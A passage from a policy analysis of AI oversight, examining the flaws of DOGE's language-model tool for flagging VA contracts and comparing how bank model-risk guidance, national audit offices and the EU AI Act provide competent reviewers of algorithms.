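The VA wanted to know whether it needed each contract, but no database records that. Lavingia substituted two questions that a model might answer from the contract's text: how close is the service to patient care, and could VA employees provide it? In his instructions, which ProPublica printed with commentary, he sorted services into levels. Level 0 is direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and level 1 is necessary consultants whose work employees could not do. He told the model not to flag either level, but to flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and anything that employees could easily take over.

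The model's answer is a learned proxy, but nobody chose a label for this task. OpenAI trained the model without veterans' contracts in mind, and Lavingia did no further training. His instructions defined which contracts were worth keeping, as a label would have. In the call-centre example, a data scientist could compare the score with the label. Lavingia's instructions came with no correct answers, so a proper test would have to begin with people who know the contracts deciding some cases by hand.

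The threshold for flagging a contract also depended on the prompt's wording. For work outside core medical services and benefits processing, Lavingia told the model to "be more aggressive about termination" with indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency orders goods or services as it needs them. No data scientist could predict how many more contracts that phrase would flag. A procurement officer would object that a contract's type reflects how the government orders something and has little to do with whether the government needs it.

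### The faults and who could have found them

The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model the VA already had under contract. Experts pointed out that OpenAI's models accept inputs more than 50 times as long. Recognising that the limit was a serious fault takes knowledge of both programming and procurement. A programmer would spot the limit immediately but might think an opening summary is enough to classify a contract. Procurement experts know how little those pages contain. They said, for example, that the first pages were very unlikely to mention diversity programmes, which Lavingia had told the model to flag but which it rarely flagged.

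Undefined terms in the instructions were easier to catch. The instructions don't define "core medical/benefits" or give criteria for when a consultant is necessary. One line told the model to distinguish medical from psychosocial support but didn't specify which to keep. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. Its stated reason was that connectivity is far removed from clinical care. Anyone who has worked in a hospital would reject that answer, even without knowing how a language model works.

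Someone who knows hospitals would also spot problems with terms that look clear to an outsider. Lavingia listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable and "maintenance of critical medical equipment" as something to keep, but the first is a common name for the hospital department that does the second. He also listed as munchable "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services". Hospitals compile cancer registries, their records of patients' tumours and treatment, through these tasks, though the terms sound like paperwork. ProPublica separately reported that hospital staff had warned about cancelled registry contracts, one of which DOGE had marked "for immediate termination". It is unclear whether the tool had selected that contract.

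Either kind of expert could have caught the wrong contract values. The model reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page, and sometimes the code had given it an outdated version of the contract. A data scientist would have distrusted a figure that appeared 1,100 times, and a procurement officer would have looked up the values in USASpending, a public database. The errors probably did not affect which contracts the model flagged, because Lavingia's second set of instructions supplied the contract's text again instead of the figures from the first. They could still mislead anyone who used the list to decide which contracts to examine first.

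The model's judgements about medical services were the hardest fault to see without both kinds of expertise. It flagged more than 500 contracts because it judged that employees could easily take over the work. A contract does not show whether a hospital has staff to spare, and the VA had a hiring freeze and a goal of cutting about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. Lavingia also asked the model to consider whether maintenance prices were reasonable, but gave it no prices for comparison. A hospital manager might assume that the software had checked staffing records, while a data scientist would know that it had seen only a few pages of text but might not know how short of staff the hospitals were.

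In one case the model entered "not found" for every detail of a contract and still flagged it, on the grounds that without evidence of clinical support the service was presumably administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. It describes the lifts as critical safety devices. A data scientist could have discovered this behavior without knowing what a ceiling lift is, by submitting a blank page and checking whether the model flagged it.

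ProPublica noticed that every clarification Lavingia added after past mistakes concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. He thought someone at DOGE had probably told him the tool was not "being aggressive enough". Each such correction makes the model more likely to flag contracts wrongly, and a data scientist would have wanted examples of both kinds of error. This fits Cofone and Strandburg's idea of misdirected effort well, because DOGE could see a missed saving, while the harm from losing a necessary contract would fall on hospitals and patients.

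### How journalists put the pieces together

The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes how the reporters worked. A source approached Vernal Coleman, who was covering the VA, with internal documents and later supplied the code, some of its results and the contracts it had flagged. Brandon Roberts, a journalist on ProPublica's news applications team, analysed the code and the results. The team checked government contracting websites to see which contracts the VA had cancelled, and tried to talk to people who knew what each one did. They also showed the material to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all called the code flawed.

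Lavingia had already published a version of the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in late March, with Musk's approval. The leak added the model's answers and the contracts, so the reporters could compare the instructions with the model's answers and with what the VA had bought. Nobody could have found the ceiling-lift error from the instructions alone, because in them Lavingia had told the model to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment.

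Lavingia explained on the record why he had used an old model and where the one-sided corrections came from, but only after DOGE had removed him in May. Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025) reports that the removal came the day after the magazine Fast Company published an interview with him. An overseer could hardly rely on a leak followed by a candid explanation from the developer.

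The reporters were looking for faults and did not draw a random sample, so their examples show that the tool made serious errors but not what share of the 2,000 flags were wrong.

### What the human reviewers did

Lavingia agreed that the tool made mistakes and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed a lack of time and proper tools. *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary* quotes him as writing that security rules had stopped him from installing Python, a common programming language, on his government laptop. He also said VA staff had corrected the contract values, and that no contract ended "without human review". He gave the staff a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

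The VA called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Its press secretary told ProPublica that senior leaders, contracting officials and the career experts responsible for the contracts had taken part in careful reviews. If they did, the tool's errors may have done little damage.

The most detailed evidence on those reviews concerns a round that began before the tool existed. On 21 February 2025, VA officials received instructions to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). One person would have had about 38 seconds for each action. Many people shared the work, but some offices still missed the deadline. Four days later, VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations anyway. Before Lavingia's analysis, an email had limited staff to 255 characters to justify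 keeping a contract.

The number of contracts proposed for termination fell as the reviews continued, which suggests that the experts' knowledge helped once they had time to apply it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a commentary on the same findings, the VA's questionnaire for these reviews covered whether a contract provided direct care to veterans and whether it required specialised skills that the VA could not hire. Lavingia put nearly the same questions to the model. The staff could check the answers with the hospitals concerned, but the model had only the opening pages of each contract.

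### Cancellations and what inspectors found

ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the VA had cancelled by June 2025. One paid to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop better cancer treatments, and another paid for tools to measure and improve nursing care. This overlap does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. The tool also cannot explain the largest announced batch, because the VA announced on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia arrived, that it would cancel those 585 contracts.

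That date appears in a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), in which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. They wanted to know which contracts on Lavingia's list the VA had terminated, what instructions he had received and who had approved his code.

The inspector general reported in September 2026 that, of 2,210 contract actions, the VA had terminated 435, terminated and later reinstated 100, and never terminated the other 1,675. The 435 had a total value of about $1.1 billion, some of which the VA had already spent, and 86% of them were for consulting. The inspector general also found that contracting officials had generally followed federal purchasing rules. A VA spokesman said the department had saved more than $1 billion with "no negative impact whatsoever" on care, but the inspector general did not calculate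 savings. Military Times reports no finding about the AI tool, so the senators' questions about it appear to remain unanswered.

The inspectors found mistakes much like the model's. The VA had told Congress that one contract was worth more than $21 billion when its value was about $74 million. VA officials blamed a dashboard that miscalculated values and employees who did not know contracting terms. Ordinary software can evidently produce the same kind of error when its users cannot recognise an implausible figure.

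A lack of technical knowledge probably doesn't explain why the inspector general did not examine the tool. The same office has reviewed the chat tools that VA clinicians use, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. VA leaders had likened those tools to a search engine, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because such tools combine information into new text.

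The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to check the savings DOGE claimed across the government. DOGE did not respond to its requests for meetings or documents, according to Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT* (2026).

### Does plain English make data science unnecessary?

This case offers support for the view that an overseer needs only domain knowledge if anyone can read the instructions. A law professor, a public-policy professor and a former government contracting official made many of the most useful criticisms of Lavingia's instructions. Roberts says reporters do not need "any AI experience" to ask what happens if a tool flags something incorrectly.

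But a reader of Lavingia's instructions can only guess how the model will apply them, whereas the formula for the four-variable reoffending score gives an exact result for any defendant. Lavingia listed 17 kinds of audit and inspection that the model should spare, so a compliance officer who read only the instructions would have concluded that contracts for audits and compliance work were safe. The model still flagged many of them. In one answer it described such work as "essential" to accurate medical records and billing, then flagged the contract as a "soft service".

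To find out how often this happened, a data scientist would need to design a test and contracting officers would need to carry it out. The officers could judge a random sample of 100 of the 2,000 flagged contracts without seeing the model's reasons. If they considered 40 of the 100 necessary, the model probably flagged 30% to 50% of the 2,000 wrongly, or 600 to 1,000 contracts. They could then judge a sample of unflagged contracts to estimate how many unnecessary ones the model had missed. Running the model twice on the same contracts would show whether its answers were stable.

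The VA had asked its staff to review ten times that many contracts in a single day, so a test of this size was feasible. It would still depend on experienced contracting officers, and U.S. Medicine reports that the VA has reduced its contracting staff. The GAO has advised the department to work out which critical skills it needs and to close any gaps.

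## Rules that require competent reviewers: banks, public audit offices and the EU AI Act

Researchers with unusual access to a hospital's data found the flaw in the health-care score, and journalists with leaked files found the faults in the VA's tool. Overseers can't count on such access or leaks, so some rules try to put competent reviewers in place in advance. American bank regulators did this in 2011 for the models that banks use. Five European audit offices wrote a guide in 2020 for auditors of government algorithms. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the expertise that national authorities must have on staff.

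### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value securities and to estimate how much capital they need. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of these models. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was numbered SR 11-7, and bankers came to call the whole framework by that number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

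The guiding principle of the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should generally have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result of the review, and banks can tie reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. Reviewers also need the skills to analyse the model, explicit authority to challenge its developers, and a boss with enough standing to make the bank act.

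Reviewers need good incentives to address the principal-agent problem, competence to address the coordination failure, and enough influence that the organisation does not ignore the faults they find.

The competence standard amounted to dual expertise. Validators might need "a high level of technical expertise", and they should also have "a significant degree of familiarity with the line of business using the model". The agencies did not think the business could critique the model by itself, because people who use a model seldom challenge a result that favours them.

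### One credit model under review

A hypothetical bank wants to predict which applicants for personal loans will fall 90 days behind on their payments within two years. Under the 2011 guidance, validation has three core elements. The first is conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, data and assumptions.

A data scientist would point out that the bank has repayment records only for applicants it accepted. A lending officer might remember that the bank let struggling borrowers skip payments during part of the period, so some failing loans look healthy in the data. The label means something different in those months, and the file may not show the change. Under the guidance, banks should identify, justify and document any proxies in their data, which gives the data scientist and the lending officer a reason to discuss these problems.

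Ongoing monitoring, the second element, includes studying overrides, cases in which staff overrule the model. Suppose the model rejects many seasonal workers because the form asks for last month's income, but loan officers approve 100 of them anyway. The model predicted 12 defaults among these 100, and only three occur. Under the guidance, overrides that consistently improve results often mean that the model needs revision. A loan officer can explain why the model overestimated the risk (a ski instructor who applies in June has no income to report). A data scientist would add that the officers presumably chose the safest of the rejected applicants, so the three defaults don't show that the bank should have accepted all the rejected seasonal workers.

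The third element, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts that 3% of the 2,000 borrowers in one band of scores will default, which is 60 people, and 81 do. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far chance usually moves the total, is

√(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6

The result is 2.8 standard deviations above the prediction, and a validator would normally conclude that the model underestimates risk. But borrowers who share an employer tend to default together. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of borrowers. A correlation of 0.001 roughly triples the variance, raising the standard deviation to 13.2. The 81 defaults are then 1.6 standard deviations above the prediction, which is not very surprising. A statistician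 knows the formula but is less likely than a lending officer to know that many of these borrowers worked at a factory that closed.

A bank that buys a model may not see its code or training data. The guidance still called for the bank to validate the model. The bank should require the vendor to explain how it developed the model, provide test results, and state where the model might not work. It should also find out how well the vendor's data represent its own customers. Without the code, the bank can rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input and observing the output. If an applicant's score drops by 40 points when the time at their current address falls from 24 months to 23, the bank can ask the vendor why. It can also rely more on benchmarking, which means comparing the model with another model or data source. Finally, the bank should test the model's predictions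 against the outcomes of its own loans.

These steps would not necessarily reveal why the vendor chose its label, but they go well beyond what most hospitals did with Epic's sepsis alert, which no supervisor expected them to test. A common rule also gives buyers more bargaining power, because a vendor can turn away one bank that demands development records but would have no market if it refused every bank. This partly answers Cofone and Strandburg's worry about decision-makers who lack the developer's information, since the supervisor makes getting that information part of the decision-maker's job.

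### Does it work, or does it produce paper?

Little evidence is public, because validation reports and examiners' findings are mostly confidential. The best-known case is a failure at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, the bank's model reviewers approved a new way of calculating the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The new calculation roughly halved the reported risk when the trading unit was over its limit. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

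The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found that a spreadsheet divided the change between two rates by their sum instead of their average, which made every change half as large as it should have been. The reviewers knew that staff copied figures between spreadsheets by hand. The investigators found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the trading unit and may have been readier to overlook such problems. On this account, the reviewers' influence and incentives were weak, and better qualifications alone would not have helped much. The case is little evidence of how often validation fails, because a review that prevents a loss does not make the news.

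Another criticism is that validation turns into paperwork. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to document how they developed, chose, tested and monitored their models, and the extent and clarity of documentation was one sign of a good review. Examiners can see documents more easily than the thinking behind them, so banks have a reason to produce paperwork. A validator could write 100 pages about the credit model without asking whether the bank had let borrowers skip payments.

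In 2025 the OCC told small banks that the guidance did not require them to validate every model each year. Under the original text, banks were to review models at least annually, but a review could simply confirm earlier work, and smaller banks might do much less. The OCC presumably issued the clarification because some banks or examiners had read the guidance more strictly. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, says in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that the old guidance predated generative AI, created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate. The association represents the banks that bear the cost of compliance, so it is a better source on the guidance's burden than on its benefits.

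### What replaced the guidance in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and issued a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation but omits much of the earlier detail.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise of reviewers | Technical skill and familiarity with the line of business | "Appropriate expertise", with technical and modelling knowledge singled out for validation |
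| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Bought models | Banks should require evidence from the vendor | Sound practice includes understanding the vendor's model |
| Harm from bad models | Financial loss, poor decisions or damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks it is meant for | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
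| Consequence of ignoring it | Supervisors expected banks' policies to conform | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The first row matters most for dual expertise. The agencies still describe model development as often multidisciplinary, and they encourage developers to listen to the people who use the model. A careful bank will read "appropriate expertise" to include knowledge of lending. But if a validation team consists only of statisticians, an examiner can no longer cite a sentence that requires broader expertise.

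The definition of harm also leaves out the person the decision is about. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses loses a loan, while the bank loses a little interest and never discovers the error, because it cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid. Laws against discrimination in lending still apply. However, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies' package also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance as well as financial soundness.

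It is hard to predict how much the change in legal status will matter. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office had classed SR 11-7 as a rule for congressional review, although its issuers called it guidance. According to the article, examiners are likely to keep asking questions whatever the new text is called. If they do, banks will have to guess what standard examiners are applying.

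The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the April text because they considered both new and fast-changing. Agentic systems take actions as well as producing text. Ordinary credit scores remain covered. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. In November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners. The framework has 16 components, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, including limits on what a system may do, human approval for consequential decisions, and records detailed enough to reconstruct the system's significant actions.

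The framework creates no new requirements. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a method for ranking uses by how much damage a failure could do. In the OCC's examples, real-time credit decisions fall in the highest of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. One factor is whether the bank can trace an output to a reason good enough for the notice sent to a refused applicant. A reviewer would have to check that this was the actual reason for the output, since the VA's model produced fluent reasons for flagging contracts that its instructions excluded.

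### What public auditors need to know

National audit offices examine how governments spend money and run their programmes, and report to parliaments. In October 2020 the offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint white paper on auditing machine-learning algorithms, with a catalogue of risks, questions and tests. They drew on scientific research, earlier audits of software projects and pilot audits of machine learning, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof.

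AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* is intended for auditors with some knowledge of quantitative methods but no expert knowledge of machine learning. Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that auditors do "not necessarily" need highly specialised knowledge. He recommends some questions that any project auditor could ask, such as whether the agency had a clear goal and, if consultants built the model, who will maintain it when they leave.

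The question about goals can help an auditor find a bad label. If a hospital manager answers "to find the sickest patients", the auditor can ask what the score predicts. But Beckstrom makes his answer conditional on the agency having good documentation and staff who understand the model. Where both are missing, the auditor needs more skill. Some of Beckstrom's other checks require it in any case, such as reproducing the model, comparing it with alternatives and finding out whether developers tested it on the data they built it with.

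The white paper therefore calls for different skills depending on how closely auditors examine a model. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the British participant, the National Audit Office, lists an understanding of machine-learning principles, common coding languages and cloud services. Knowing the principles is enough to interview an agency about how it manages its model, but auditors who want to rerun the model have to read and write code.

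The British auditors also describe what tends to go wrong inside agencies. Developers concentrate on numerical measures of performance and may neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who will own the product may explain their needs poorly. Agencies without their own specialists buy a model or hire consultants, and may not understand what they are running. The auditors, who inspect government software, give much the same diagnosis that Strandburg reached from theory.

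Audit offices have an advantage over a new AI regulator because many of their staff have spent years auditing hospitals, tax offices or benefits agencies. They mostly need to add data science. The European Court of Auditors' *Data Science and Analytics in public audit*, a presentation of its training programme, lists an eight-hour introduction to data science, eight hours on machine learning and a two-hour module on auditing an AI system. The two-hour module can teach an experienced auditor which questions to ask and when to call a colleague, but it is too short to prepare anyone to rebuild a model.

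The Dutch office has gone furthest in using such methods. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* reports that demand for oversight grew after a court in The Hague found that SyRI, a government fraud-detection system, breached European law. The Dutch auditors first surveyed central government's algorithms. Most were simple, and only simple ones took decisions automatically. They found no fully self-learning algorithms and reported that they had been able to examine every algorithm they chose, so none was a black box to them.

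The Netherlands Court of Audit built a framework for auditing algorithms that covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics. In 2022 it published an audit of nine government algorithms against the framework's basic requirements. Three met all the requirements, while the other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

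Several of these failings are management problems that a trained generalist can find, which supports Beckstrom's answer. The Dutch auditors could also demand access, unlike the firms that audit hiring software in New York. The results are less reassuring about harder cases, because an agency can meet every requirement on security and governance and still predict the wrong thing. The audits also describe a government that mostly used simple algorithms, whereas an official can now have a language model sort contracts in a day.

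An audit office does not depend on fees from the agency it inspects and generally answers to parliament, so it has less reason to be lenient. Its main limits are that it can examine only a few systems, usually after they have gone into use, and that it can normally recommend changes but not order them.

### What the EU AI Act asks of authorities

The AI Act imposes duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring, deciding on public benefits and parts of police work. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. Under Article 70(3), each country must give its authorities adequate money and infrastructure, and enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant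 standards and laws. Governments must reassess these staffing and resource needs every year.

This list is long and more specific than anything in the American guidance, but it does not mention recruitment, lending, teaching or policing. An authority could employ every kind of expert on it and still lack knowledge of the field in which a system is used, such as why people leave call-centre jobs.

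The EU AI Act brings some domain knowledge into oversight by assigning certain systems to existing regulators. Financial supervisors normally oversee the AI systems that banks use to provide financial services, so the people who check a credit-scoring system should know lending. The Act assigns police and border systems mainly to data protection authorities, which know privacy law better than police work. Hiring software has no obvious specialist regulator, and each government has to decide who will oversee it.

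Article 77 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documents that the Act obliges companies to keep, if they need these for their work. If the documents don't show whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, and the authority must involve them closely.

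Suppose an equality body receives complaints that a hiring score penalises women who return from maternity leave. Its lawyers know how employers treat career breaks, and the market surveillance authority has people who can run the software on pairs of applications that differ only in a one-year gap. Article 77 lets them combine their knowledge, which was so valuable in the earlier worked example. This testing starts only when the equality body makes a reasoned request, so somebody there has to suspect the career-break variable first.

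Article 31 sets separate rules for notified bodies, the private or public organisations that certify products before sale. They must be independent of the developer and have permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system. They may subcontract, but must keep enough competence in-house to judge the subcontractor's work. Under the 2011 American guidance, a bank that hired outside validators similarly needed someone inside the bank who could evaluate their results.

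These standards are sensible, but they matter chiefly for products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. Developers of hiring and credit software assess their own compliance, so the competence of notified bodies does not improve oversight of most systems used to decide about job applicants and borrowers.

The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the European Commission selects for their knowledge of AI. The panel mainly advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. National authorities can also ask its members for help, but may have to pay for it. A small country could get a data scientist's help this way, but the panel was not designed to provide people who know hospitals or personnel departments.

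It is not yet known whether these provisions work, because the duties they support have not begun. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Governments were due to name their authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, its reasons included these delays and the lack of finished technical standards.

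The extra time could help authorities that use it to recruit, but it also gives finance ministries an excuse to wait. Article 70(3) does not define "adequate", and an applicant who suspects that her national authority has no data scientist cannot fine it. The Commission can take a government to court for breaching EU law, but that process is slow and poorly suited to filling a vacancy.

### Where the experts should work

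Each sector's regulator could employ its own data scientists, as American bank supervisors have done. The OCC's contact for questions about the 2026 guidance is its chief economist, who works in the office of the chief examiner. Examiners return to the same banks, can demand documents, and know what a loan file should look like. This arrangement is vulnerable to capture, in which a regulator comes to share the outlook of the industry it oversees. The OCC depends largely on fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank can switch to a state charter to change regulators. The bankers' association had long lobbied for the April revision and welcomed it, but that alone doesn't prove capture, since the 2011 guidance plainly needed an update.

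A sector regulator may also be too small to employ good data scientists or keep them busy. The FDA has engineers and statisticians, but a state agency that licenses care homes probably does not. Several regulators can spread the cost by sharing a technical unit, much as Strandburg suggested for small agencies. The British regulators for competition, communications, data protection and finance already study algorithm audits together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Europe's data protection authorities commission work from a pool of outside experts. The European Data Protection Board's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), which came out of this arrangement, sets out a method for examining a machine-learning system stage by stage.

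The shared unit's distance from the cases is a bigger problem than its loyalty. It answers only the questions that other agencies think to ask, and its staff get no credit for finding a fault if the sector regulator then ignores it. The department that enforced the hiring law could consult New York's technology office but seldom did. Borrowed experts also have their own interests. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who wrote the European checklist, founded the audit firm Eticas. Few people know this work and many of them earn a living from it, though her stake in auditing doesn't make the checklist bad.

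The arithmetic of the earlier example shows when a shared unit of data specialists detects more problems than an in-house analyst. Suppose a sector regulator finds the relevant domain fact with probability 0.9, but its one junior analyst finds the data fact with probability only 0.4. The analyst works alongside the domain staff, and they pool their findings with probability 0.8. The probability of detection is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.29. A shared unit with better specialists raises the probability of finding the data fact to 0.9, but it outperforms the in-house analyst only if the two offices pool their findings with probability above 0.36. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government should worry at least as much about how the unit works with its clients as about whom it hires.

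A single AI agency, such as the one Spain created in 2023, goes further and takes over enforcement. Such an agency can offer specialists a career, and it can notice when schools, insurers and job centres are all using the same vendor's faulty score. It also covers uses such as hiring that no sector regulator oversees. But it would depend on the companies it inspects to explain what a score means in their field, which gives them ample opportunity to mislead it. Because it deals only with AI, it might also come to see its role as serving the AI industry. And it could mistake a flaw in lending or medicine for a flaw in software, as New York's regulators nearly did when they blamed the health-care score's use of past spending.

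An outside audit firm can pair a statistician with a nurse for one job and with a recruiter for the next, while no regulator could keep every such specialist on its payroll. But the DRCF found that outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, auditors can enter the market without any assurance of their quality. There is also the familiar risk that whoever pays for the audit chooses the auditor. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" to mean audits that give cover to a poor system, and calls for rules on who conducts an audit, what is audited, why and how.

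The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter requirements for auditors than New York did. It makes the largest online platforms pay for yearly independent audits by auditors with proven technical competence and expertise in risk management. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* reviews these provisions alongside Britain's Online Safety Act, and predicts that technology companies and traditional audit firms will develop the practice together. If so, the audited companies will help decide what counts as a good audit.

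Changing who pays auditors can make them less lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with firms that audit factories' pollution. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far fewer polluting factories as compliant, and the factories cut their emissions. The same arrangement could work for hiring software, but it would only reduce leniency, since an auditor who measures the wrong thing will do so whoever pays. The choice of a label is also harder to recheck than a smokestack reading.

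Where a field already has a capable regulator, the best arrangement is probably to leave responsibility with that regulator and lend it data scientists for months at a time, long enough for them to learn the subject. The regulator would then have to act on the findings in its own name. Hiring has no sector regulator to receive such help, so the case for a general AI agency is stronger there. Either type of agency could use outside auditors for routine tests if it chose them itself and collected their fees from the companies. Courts that appoint their own experts face the same shortage of independent specialists, and a permanent public team would give judges someone to ask besides the parties.

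These arrangements achieve little unless decision-makers have a duty to find out how the models they rely on work. The 2011 bank guidance came closest to such a duty, because it expected banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built. An examiner could then start from the bank's answers about a model, whereas Wisconsin's judges found that nobody in court could answer their questions about one.
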